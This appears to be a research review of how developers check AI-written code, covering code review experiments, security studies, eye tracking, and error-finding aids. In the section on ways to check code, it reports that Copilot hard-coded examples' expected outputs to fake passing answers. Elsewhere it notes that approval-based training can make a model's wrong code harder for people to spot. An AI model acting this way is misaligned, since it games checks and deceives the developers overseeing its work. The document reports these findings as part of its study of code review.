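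One of the IBM engineers had worried that working from AI drafts might leave people with a poorer understanding of the code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig studied this in a newer experiment, reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). They had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java method by themselves and another with a chatbot, then planted errors in both and asked the participants to find them. On average, people found 11% more of the errors in code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster. Those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well.

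The participants wrote new code rather than a translation, and the chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The chatbot saved them a significant amount of time writing the code, but in larger programs they may have to spend some of that time understanding the code when something breaks.

### What stronger models change

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 experiment with a current model. The drafts would be far better, because current models translate most short Java functions into Python correctly, while between 11% and 67% of the methods in TransCoder's drafts worked. An engineer with half an hour to translate a program like the trie from scratch would have little chance of matching a current model's draft.

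Better drafts would also leave less for people to improve and make the remaining errors harder to find. A reader who checked three of TransCoder's methods could expect to find a broken one. If a model got 99% of functions right, the reader would have to check about 100 on average to find an error. Running the code would also reveal less, because fewer of the errors would stop the program immediately. We don't know whether a person could improve such a draft in 30 minutes. To find out, a new experiment would need to score the unedited drafts as well, as Weisz and colleagues did.

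Real projects are also much larger than a trie. For *AlphaTrans* (2024), two people manually corrected AI translations of several Java projects into Python. Correcting one of them, a library for validating data, took 34 hours, with 3,585 lines added and 2,416 deleted. Agents can now do more of this work themselves. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) describes a system of agents that translates whole projects and writes extra tests for functions that the existing tests don't cover. On one benchmark of 100 projects, 89 of its translations compiled, 48 more than with an earlier agent, though code that compiles can still contain errors that a compiler doesn't report.

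Having another model read the code is not yet a safe substitute for running both programs. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two programs behave the same, using human-written code in C++, Java and Python. The models were unreliable, especially when the two programs were in different languages.

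## Experiments on how often people accept wrong code

In the translation experiments, people produced programs and researchers counted the faults. A reviewer decides only whether to accept or reject someone else's finished change.

Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, tested how well 385 developers decide whether to accept code. Each developer reviewed a set of code changes that included a *revision*, a small rewrite proposed in response to a reviewer's comment. On sites such as GitHub, a developer can accept a revision with a single action.

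Some developers reviewed simple code and others complex code. A label attributed the revision to either a human or an AI. Some of the revisions were correct and others weren't, so each decision fell into one of four groups:

| | Developer accepts | Developer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Revision is correct | right decision | under-reliance |
| Revision is wrong | over-reliance | right decision |

Rejecting wrong revisions raises the detection rate, and rejecting correct ones raises the false alarm rate.

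Developers accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistically supported evidence that the label affected developers' decisions or changed the effect of complexity.

Singh and colleagues had predicted the effect of complexity, reasoning that complex code takes more mental effort and leaves people less certain, so they rely more on the suggestion. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that errors in complex code are harder to see, even for someone who gives the suggestion no extra trust. In either case, reviewers are worst at judging the code they are most likely to want help with.

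The experiment found no effect of the label, but this is weaker evidence because the sample may be too small to detect a modest difference. If half of the developers saw a wrong revision, about 96 people judged one under each label. With groups of that size, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points.

Smaller experiments with labels have had mixed results. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe one by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when a label attributed them to a machine, in this case an automated repair tool from before language models. In another, by Tang and colleagues, 28 students repaired AI-written code, and those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking. Of the 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 64.9% rated their initial trust in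 AI-written pull requests lower, but Singh and colleagues' result suggests that such doubts may not lead people to reject more wrong code.

Some experiments show two groups the same code but label it differently, to test what people do when they believe an AI wrote it. Because the code is the same, these experiments can't show whether AI models' mistakes are harder to spot than human ones. There is some evidence that training a model on human approval can make its wrong programs harder for people to spot.

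### Reviewing code written by people

Reviewers also reject good code written by people. LeadDev, a software engineering publication, describes a study in which maintainers of open-source projects, including scikit-learn and pytest, reviewed patches without knowing where they came from. The researchers included human-written patches that they knew were good, all of which passed the automated tests. The maintainers approved only 68% of them.

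Maintainers can reject a working patch because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the project, so the other 32% is not a false alarm rate for logic errors. It is still a useful baseline for the 296 AI-written patches in the same study. The maintainers' merge rate for AI patches was on average 24.2 percentage points below what automated test scores suggested. Without the human patches for comparison, a reader might assume that maintainers approve nearly all good code.

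Detection rates for human-written code are hard to get from ordinary project records, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. Some published figures can be mistaken for detection rates. *Modern Code Review*, a teaching text, cites a study of 212,687 pull requests in which 66% to 75% of the defects that reviewers found were in requests of 200 to 400 lines. These percentages don't account for the defects that reviewers missed.

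Experiments can avoid this problem by using code with known errors, but many were designed to compare ways of reviewing. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists several. Hanam and colleagues gave 11 practitioners and students a tool that analyzes what a change affects, and people who used it found more bugs. In another experiment, 183 students did five reviews each, and adding game-like features to the review tool did not change the quality of their reviews.

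A detection rate from one such experiment wouldn't apply to another, because it depends on the errors the researchers chose. Almost anyone would notice a function that always returns zero, but far fewer would notice the rounding error in the translated averaging function. The developers who saw the human label in Singh and colleagues' experiment are a better baseline for AI code, because they judged the same revisions under the same conditions as those who saw the AI label.

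### Adopting AI-written JavaScript

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, studied what makes people use AI-written code. They recruited programmers online and kept 173 of 251 responses, after removing those from people who seemed to have made little effort or sought outside help. About 46% of the remaining participants were IT professionals and 30% were students in related fields.

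Each participant had up to ten minutes to solve a short programming puzzle in JavaScript. They then saw a solution by ChatGPT 4 and could use all, part or none of it to improve their own. Half of the prepared solutions had comments explaining the code. To measure adoption, the researchers compared each participant's final program with the AI's, line by line and by underlying structure.

People who received commented code adopted more of it. Expertise made no significant difference, and neither did people's stated attitudes to AI coding tools. Only seven participants left their own program unchanged after seeing the AI's. The effect of comments is not especially secure, since the statistical model as a whole only just reached significance. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.46 for the model, but the accompanying F statistic corresponds to about 0.046.)

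All of the AI's solutions in this experiment were correct, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people accept wrong code. Adopting the solution was sensible, and if comments affected reliance at all, they reduced under-reliance. The researchers list the lack of errors as a limitation and suggest testing whether experts are more selective when some of the code is wrong.

Comments might well have the same effect on wrong code. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which even poor comments made people think code was more readable. For example, a translator might write "same rounding as the Java version" above `(a + b) // 2`. The comment is false, but it could keep a careful reader from checking whether the rounding matches.

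In an early trial version of the experiment, participants didn't have to attempt the puzzle before seeing the AI's solution, and many copied the solution without fully understanding the problem. The researchers later required an attempt first, partly to prevent this. Programmers at work can often skip that step, so the published experiment may make them look more careful than they usually are.

Serafini and colleagues tested wrong answers by altering ChatGPT's responses to include insecure code. According to the summary in *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), developers frequently trusted suggestions such as MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords that attackers can break, and failed to check them properly. They used less of the insecure code when they received security prompts and guidelines.

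### Security holes and confidence

A program with a security hole, like one with a logic error, often runs normally and gives the right result for ordinary inputs. Suppose a function should open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`, and it checks that the requested path starts with those letters. It will correctly open `/safedir/notes.txt` and reject `/private.txt`. But `/safedir/../private.txt` also passes the check, and the function will open the private file because the two dots mean "go up one folder".

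In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people programming tasks that included encrypting text, restricting access to a folder and adding a record to a database. They chose at random who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and 33 people had it and 14 didn't. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web and run their code.

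Participants with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than those without it in four of the five tasks the researchers analyzed. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. The study became a standard reference on overconfidence in AI code, but its comparison group was small, and 85% of the participants were students.

Later researchers often cite it alongside two other experiments. Sandoval and colleagues had students write C code, and Asare and colleagues used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built into the programmer's editor. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares these three experiments and reports a fourth.

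| Experiment | Participants | AI tool | Security of code written with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | at most 10% more critical security bugs |
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex | significantly less secure |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | more secure, but only on the harder problem |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | no significant difference |

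None of these studies exactly replicates Perry and colleagues' study, because the tasks, languages and tools differ. Together, they don't support the claim that AI assistance generally makes code less secure. The tools also changed during this period. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a repeat of an early test of AI suggestions, in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%.

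In an experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, 44 professionals each did one Java task with Copilot and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. The researchers told participants that they would evaluate the code for both correctness and security.

Copilot helped people get the code working. Everyone completed the connection task, but it took an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

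None of the programs that the researchers checked for security was fully secure, whether or not it was written with Copilot. In the connection task, for example, every program failed to check that the server's name matched the name on its security certificate, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have impersonated the server. A program without this check still connects to the right server, so someone who ran it and saw it connect would have no reason to suspect a problem.

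After each task, participants rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in only 11 of the 88 ratings, 8 of the 44 for work done alone and 3 of the 44 for work with Copilot. The difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' finding about overconfidence, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

The participants recognized only about one insecure solution in eight. But "fully secure" required several protections at once, and some people may have felt that meeting most of them was enough. The experiment also can't show how often people wrongly doubt secure code, because nobody wrote a fully secure program.

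Only two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". It fixed 13 of 14 connections that used or allowed an outdated encryption standard, and 42% of those that lacked the name check. It didn't address several of the faults in the Gmail task.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may add such protections unprompted. But engineers in a more recent study still didn't ask for security at the outset. Bappy and colleagues watched 15 professional engineers write code with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, between November 2025 and January 2026. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, including some who had just explained the relevant risks in an interview. The engineers also trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree.

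### How many errors get through

The share of a team's accepted code that is wrong depends on both the detection rate and how much of the code was wrong to begin with.

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 changes, of which 20 are wrong, and flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The reviewer flags 12 wrong changes and 8 right ones, then approves the other 80. Eight of those 80, or 10%, are wrong.

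Now suppose the team switches to a better tool, and only 5 changes in 100 are wrong. The same reviewer catches 3 of the 5 and flags 9 or 10 of the 95 good ones. The reviewer approves about 88 changes, and 2 of them are wrong. The accepted code is much better, but about three in four of the reviewer's flags are now on good changes.

| Wrong changes in 100 | Errors caught | Good changes flagged | Errors approved | Approved changes that are wrong | Flags that are false |
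|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 3 | 9.5 | 2 | 2.3% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.4% | 94% |

In general, if *p* is the share of changes that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

- Share of approved changes that are wrong = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]
- Share of flags that are false = (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

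The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. The share of false flags rises as wrong changes become rarer, because there are more good changes to flag by mistake and fewer errors to find. The reviewer raises fewer than two flags for each error caught when 20 changes are wrong, but more than 17 when only one is. Someone has to investigate every flag, and after many false ones, a team might reasonably question whether the reviews are worth the time.

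One response is to flag fewer changes. If the reviewer objected to only 2% of good changes instead of 10%, and still caught 3 out of 5 errors, about 39% of the flags would be false instead of 76%. But a reviewer who flags fewer changes will usually miss more errors too.

Differential testing can ease this trade-off, because a reviewer can confirm a suspicion before objecting.

The number of changes also matters. If the better tool lets the team produce 1,000 changes in the time 100 used to take, 50 of them are wrong and the reviewer misses 20. Each change is safer than before, but two and a half times as many errors reach the finished program. This assumes the reviewer can read ten times as much code with the same care.

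Singh and colleagues' result implies that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as code gets harder to follow. If that share fell from 60% to 40% in the original example, the reviewer would approve 12 of the 20 wrong changes, and about one in seven approved changes would contain an error.

### When errors become rare

These calculations assume that a reviewer who catches 60% of errors when one change in five is wrong will still catch 60% when one in a hundred is wrong. The rate may instead fall as errors become rarer. Bappy and colleagues, summarizing research on automation in general, write that people tend to become more biased towards trusting automated output when a tool performs well on average, which makes its occasional failures harder to notice.

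This is plausible for code. A reviewer who has read 50 good changes in a row has learned, correctly, that the next one is probably fine, so reading it closely seems less worthwhile. Checking less as a tool improves is reasonable, but it can mean missing a larger share of the remaining errors. Some of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed had noticed themselves becoming less careful with permission requests in a similar way.

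None of the experiments above tested this directly. Singh and colleagues asked each developer to judge a single revision, so nobody had time to grow complacent. Li, Treude and Turel used no wrong code, and the security experiments didn't vary how often the AI was wrong.

Testing whether reviewers stay alert when errors are rare would take many reviews. Suppose 30 people each read 100 changes, one of which is wrong. They would do 3,000 reviews but have only 30 chances to catch an error. If the true detection rate were 60%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 42% to 78%. An experiment in which half the changes are wrong needs far fewer reviews, but people who keep finding errors have good reason to stay alert.

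Even so, less vigilant review would not necessarily cancel out the benefit of a better tool. In the worked example, the reviewer approved 8 wrong changes out of 100 with the old tool. The new tool produces only 5, so fewer would get through even if the reviewer approved everything unread. If the new tool instead produced 10 wrong changes, the reviewer's detection rate would have to fall from 60% to 20% before as many got through as with the old tool.

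This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful and equally easy to find. If a better tool mostly eliminates the obvious ones, the detection rate will fall even if people read the code just as carefully.

### How the experiments differ from everyday review

Most of these tasks were short, and the participants hadn't written or maintained the surrounding code. Reviewers on real projects often know the code much better. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, a study of six large, successful projects, describes reviewers as experts who concentrate on changes in their own area. Someone who has maintained a billing system for years may know that it handles refunds as negative numbers and so, unlike a participant new to the code, would have a reason to check how an average rounds.

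Real reviewers can also do more than accept or reject. Gullstrand Heander (2025) found that developers reviewing code first work out what a change is for, then assess it and plan the rest of the review. As they go, they decide whether to look for more information, run the code on their own computer or check the results of automated tests. An experiment in which people only read code and choose an answer leaves out the methods most likely to expose a fault like the rounding error.

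Developers can also change their minds after accepting a suggestion. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 students and professionals work on their own or open-source projects for an hour each. The participants later undid, redid or discarded 29.4% of the actions that involved a language model. The researchers weren't counting accepted errors, and people abandon code for many reasons.

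For these reasons, experiments may make reviewers look worse than they are. But they may also make reviewers look better, because participants know that someone is studying their work and usually have only one thing to do. *Modern Code Review* advises against review sessions longer than 60 to 90 minutes and warns that reviewers become much less effective once a change exceeds 200 to 400 lines. A short task doesn't test how well someone reviews an agent's 2,000-line change at the end of a long afternoon. Someone who accepts a wrong revision of a few lines under good conditions is unlikely to do better in those conditions unless they run the code.

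## Eye tracking and screen recordings of engineers looking for errors

The review experiments recorded which changes people accepted, but not what they did before deciding. Someone who approves a wrong change may have skipped the faulty line, or read it several times without noticing the error. Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording people's screens and eye movements.

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot, then jump to another. Each rest is called a *fixation*, and each jump is a *saccade*. Researchers usually count only fixations longer than a fifth of a second, and they add up the durations to find how long someone looked at a passage. Short saccades suggest close reading, while long ones suggest skimming.

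Neither measure shows whether the reader understood the code. People may fixate on a line because they are thinking about it, because it confuses them or because their mind has wandered. Short saccades can mean that the text is difficult or that the reader is being careful. Someone who reads a passage twice in the same way doubles the time spent on it without changing the typical saccade length.

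Lopez (2025), in *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis*, compared the eye movements of 30 students debugging Java programs. Students who got an exercise right looked at broadly the same parts of the screen as those who got it wrong, and some may have looked near the faulty line but blamed another. Statistical tests did find differences between the groups in two of the three exercises, so eye movements give some indication of success, although people can look at an error without noticing it.

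### Reviewing code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) studied whether people read code differently when they think an AI wrote it. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, which came from two popular open-source projects.

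The researchers labelled some passages of code as the work of a made-up AI tool called CodeForgeAI. The label included the prompt that someone had supposedly given the tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others, so the code can't explain a difference in how they read it.

People looked longer at labelled code, mainly when it was complex. On a six-line passage with nested conditions, the label added about 5 seconds to a typical viewing time of 15 seconds. On a 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%, which implies a rise from about 25 seconds to 40. It made almost no difference to passages that people read quickly without it.

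Saccades, the eye's jumps between points on the screen, were about the same length with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code but didn't review it more thoroughly, although many said they had. Saccade length is a narrow measure of thoroughness, however. Most people would call rereading a difficult condition more thorough, yet it would add time without shortening the saccades.

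In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 changed what they looked for depending on what they expected AI to get wrong. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style, and those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic.

Fourteen participants used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven used it as an explanation of what the code did, and two did both. Participants who checked the code against the prompt looked back and forth between the two, which may account for some of the extra time.

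The files contained planted errors, but the researchers didn't record who found them, so the study doesn't show that looking longer helped. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but people also keep looking at code after they notice something odd in it. In a larger experiment, Singh and colleagues found no clear evidence that an AI label changed which revisions developers accepted.

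An older study seems to show the opposite. Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, tracked the eyes of 15 students writing a Minesweeper game, partly with GitHub Copilot and partly with a human partner. They looked at each piece of code for an average of 585 milliseconds when working with Copilot, and 664 to 696 milliseconds when working with a person. Khojah and colleagues' participants, however, had been asked to review code, not write a program. People may read AI code more quickly while writing than when reviewing is their only task.

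### Telling people that a model wrote the code

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, measured how many errors people dealt with. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, three small Java programs and 20 minutes for each. Copilot had written parts of the programs, and the researchers had chosen prompts that led it to make mistakes, such as giving lions feathers in a program for managing a zoo.

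The researchers told 14 of the 28 participants that Copilot had written the code. They told the other 14 nothing about its origin, and 11 of them didn't realize that it came from a model. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the 12 errors and the other group 44.6%, or about seven errors per person compared with five. The informed group also had a longer total fixation time, 254 seconds per task compared with 207, and reported more effort.

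This suggests that knowing the origin of code can help people check it, but the evidence is weak. The difference in errors fixed was barely statistically significant. The informed group also appeared to use Copilot more, which may have helped them fix errors. Because the score counts only repairs, it doesn't distinguish people who missed an error from those who saw it but couldn't fix it.

Participants mostly checked the code as they would check a person's. Eleven of the 28 said they first read all of it to understand what it did. Many then ran the program, sometimes adding statements that printed intermediate values. They did this about three times as often as they used a debugger, which pauses a program so the user can inspect it. They also often switched between the code and the comments that had prompted Copilot, and sometimes deleted a faulty passage and rewrote it.

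### Six ways to check code

The right way to check code depends on the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted logic errors in six short Python functions of the kind a gym might use. Each faulty function still passed a set of basic checks.

| What the function should do | Planted error | Input that exposes it | People who fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | Classes at 9–10 and 10–11 | 1 of 12 |
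| List who attended each class | Leaves people out of their second class | One person in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | An old reading listed before a new one | 4 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list without duplicates | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | A late request listed before an early one | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats capitals as different in the last step | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
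| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Engineers who read line by line work out what each statement does and whether it should do that. This can expose a wrong condition, such as the `<=` that merges back-to-back classes where `<` would keep them apart. It can also expose faked answers, as in one of Tang and colleagues' programs, where Copilot had written the examples' expected outputs into the code. Running those examples wouldn't have revealed the problem.

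Readers can miss errors that come late in a change. In *First Come First Served* (2022), a code review experiment with 106 participants, about half found each of two planted errors. Participants were more likely to find an error if its file came first.

The reader compares a translation with the original by going back and forth between them, matching each condition and loop. This exposes missing pieces and small changes, such as `size` in place of `size - 1`. It works less well when similar-looking code behaves differently in the two languages, as with Java's `/` and Python's `//`. The reader can compare new code with the specification instead, which would expose the ignored refunds if the specification mentions refunds.

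Running the code reveals errors that affect ordinary inputs. One of Tang and colleagues' programs was a calculator, and starting it showed whether the buttons were in the right places. But even if the billing function doesn't handle refunds, running it on an example without refunds gives the correct total.

A unit test reveals an error only if its input triggers that error. In the billing function, a $50 charge and a $50 refund should total zero, but the faulty version returns 50. A test with a cancelled charge looks just as relevant, yet it passes because the function handles cancellations correctly.

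Tracing means following one input through the code, by hand or in a debugger, and noting how the values change. It suits errors that involve several steps. Suppose Ana checks in to yoga and then to boxing. The faulty attendance function adds her to the yoga list and to a record of people already processed. When she checks in to boxing, the function finds her in that record and skips her. A test would show that Ana was missing from the boxing list, and a trace would also show why. But tracing is slow, and tracing an input in which Ana attended only yoga would not reveal the error.

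People can also rewrite a part they don't trust. One of Tang and colleagues' participants threw out the calculator's whole layout and made a new one. Rewriting can remove an error that nobody has located, and differential testing can show where the old and new versions' outputs differ. But the new code may have its own errors, and someone who thinks that back-to-back classes overlap will make the same mistake again.

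### Checks that missed the error

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write all six functions. Each person received two correct functions, two that failed the basic checks and two with hidden errors from the table. People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%), even though the researchers had told them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

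Few people simply accepted the code. The researchers used the recordings to trace how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Recognized the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two more attempts, people fixed the error by a different route. The largest drop came when people ran only general checks, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In five attempts, people had evidence of the error in front of them but didn't recognize it. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, people rated their confidence in the incorrect code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

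Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three functions. Participants then fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose more revealing ones and interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

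People may quickly become less vigilant when code is correct. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a function that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence.

Eye movements didn't reliably show who would find an error. Across all attempts, people made fewer fixations per minute when they succeeded. But the 16 people who fixed one hidden error and missed another made more fixations per minute on the one they fixed. Time was a better guide. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes and the rest took 5.8, though some of the difference must be the time spent making the fix.

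The tasks were short, and one participant admitted trying less hard because they seemed unimportant. Success also varied so much between functions that the overall rate of 39% is weak evidence about other code.

### How much of an agent's work people read

For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues recorded 19 Microsoft developers using an agent to work on open-source projects they already knew. The developers watched the agent work after 84% of their prompts and examined the changed lines after 67% of the responses that altered code. They tested or debugged by hand in 21 of 33 tasks. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and most of the developers had never used one like it.

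Whether people read the code can depend on how well they know the subject. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers do tasks of their own choosing. The nine working within their expertise carefully reviewed every change. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code but closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. Watching the output is a sensible fallback, but it misses errors that appear only with inputs nobody tries.

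In more recent recordings, some developers read very little source code. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, gave ten experienced web developers up to two and a quarter hours to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. The developers used Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model.

Four of the ten participants did well at passing tests and at explaining their solutions afterwards. They spent about a quarter of their time watching the agent and only 1.5% looking at source code, or about two minutes of a full session. The 1.5% excludes time spent inspecting the agent's changes before accepting them, which the researchers counted separately. Another four did worse on both measures and spent more time on source code, 7.7%, but one person accounted for most of that.

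One developer passed 112 of the 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, saying, "I didn't really look at any files." This developer asked the agent to check its own work in nearly 30% of prompts. The study had only ten participants, too few to show which habits lead to better results, and researchers can't tell from a screen recording whether someone is paying attention to an open file.

Even people who look at the changes may not read them closely. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of programmers who leave most of the coding to AI, describes them quickly scanning changes for familiar patterns. A scan like that could catch a deleted function but could miss a mistaken `(a + b) // 2`, because the expression looks familiar.

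Agents also write faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (2026) cites estimates of 140 to 200 lines of code a minute for agents and 20 to 40 for a person reading with concentration. If an agent wrote at that speed for ten minutes, a person would need 35 to 100 minutes to read the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written.

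## Trials of aids to finding errors

Researchers have built aids that show reviewers where to look or do some of the checking. Some highlight code that is likely to be wrong, and some compare several versions of the same program. Others run the code or give it to a second AI model to review.

### Highlighting uncertain code

The IBM team's 2021 prototype highlighted tokens that the translation model had given a low probability. That probability measures how predictable a token is, not whether it is right, so the highlights can mark correct code and miss errors. For example, Python programmers normally halve whole numbers with `//`, so a model is likely to give `//` a high probability even where it is a logic error.

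Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this kind of highlight with one that predicts which tokens a programmer will change. They asked 30 employees of a large technology company to correct three short Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex, with ten minutes for each. Everyone worked on one program without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted and one with predicted edits highlighted. To predict the edits, the researchers had other programmers fix the same programs first and highlighted the tokens that at least four out of six had changed.

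| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed when not highlighted | – | 23% | 47% |

People finished significantly sooner with predicted edits than with low-probability highlights, which gave no clear benefit over no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The last two rows suggest that people largely ignored the low-probability highlights but acted on the predicted edits.

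People who act on a highlight risk missing other errors. In one program, which converted numbers to base 7, the only part highlighted as likely to need editing was an unwanted zero. Deleting it made every unit test pass but left a fault that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight missed the remaining fault, about the same proportion as in the other groups. Those three submitted their code after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 and 9.1 minutes for those who missed it in the other two groups. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that highlights may make people stop looking sooner.

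The researchers could predict the edits well because they had already watched people fix the same code. Their experiment shows that accurate highlights save time, but a tool for new code needs another way to choose what to highlight.

Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, had a model write many versions of the same code and marked the parts that tended to differ. This predicted the necessary changes better than token probabilities did. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, compared several methods on code by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When a program failed its tests, they looked for the smallest change that would make it pass and counted the changed lines as wrong. They then checked how well each method had estimated the probability that a line was right, using two scores:

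- Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the estimated probability that a line is right, and *o* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- Skill score = 1 − Brier score ÷ [*b*(1 − *b*)], where *b* is the share of all lines that are right.

If 80% of lines are right, a tool that gives every line an 80% probability of being right has a Brier score of 0.16 and a skill score of 0. Its estimates are correct on average but don't help engineers decide which lines to check. Raw token probabilities had a skill score of −0.34, which is worse than giving every line the same probability. The table shows the scores after the researchers rescaled each method's estimates to fit the observed results.

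| Source of the estimate | Skill score | Chance of rating a random correct line above a random wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.03 | 61% |
| Comparing several versions | 0.13 | 72% |
| Asking a model to rate each line | 0.17 | 75% |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal data | 0.22 | 78% |

Coin flips would get 50% in the last column. The trained classifiers did much worse on kinds of code they weren't trained on. For example, those trained only on other kinds of tasks had skill scores of 0.05 to 0.08 on functions from real GitHub projects.

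More recent work has not solved the problem. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that models' confidence isn't well calibrated by default, and that the usual rescaling is unreliable for tasks such as program repair. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) cites findings that neither token probabilities nor models' ratings of their own code reliably indicate whether the code works.

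### Comparing several versions

Comparing programs' outputs is more informative than comparing their code. If two programs for the same task give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, provided that the task has only one right answer. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) is based on this idea. Suppose a model translates the Java averaging function twice, once with `(a + b) // 2` and once with `int((a + b) / 2)`. Given −4 and −3, the first version returns −4 and the second returns −3. An engineer can tell from this that something is wrong without having the Java version, but still has to find out which answer is right.

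Comparing more versions makes a disagreement more likely. In that study, generating 50 programs instead of 10 raised the detection rate by eight percentage points but took five times as much computation.

The method fails if every version makes the same mistake. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested how often this happens by repeating a 1986 experiment, using coding agents in place of human programmers. The agents wrote programs from a specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers varied the agent system, the model and the programming language, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 tests. They then ran all 48 on a million random inputs.

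Of the 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes, and the other 21 often failed on the same inputs. At least two programs were wrong on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In 121 of the 210 pairs of faulty programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and many of these pairs used different languages or agents.

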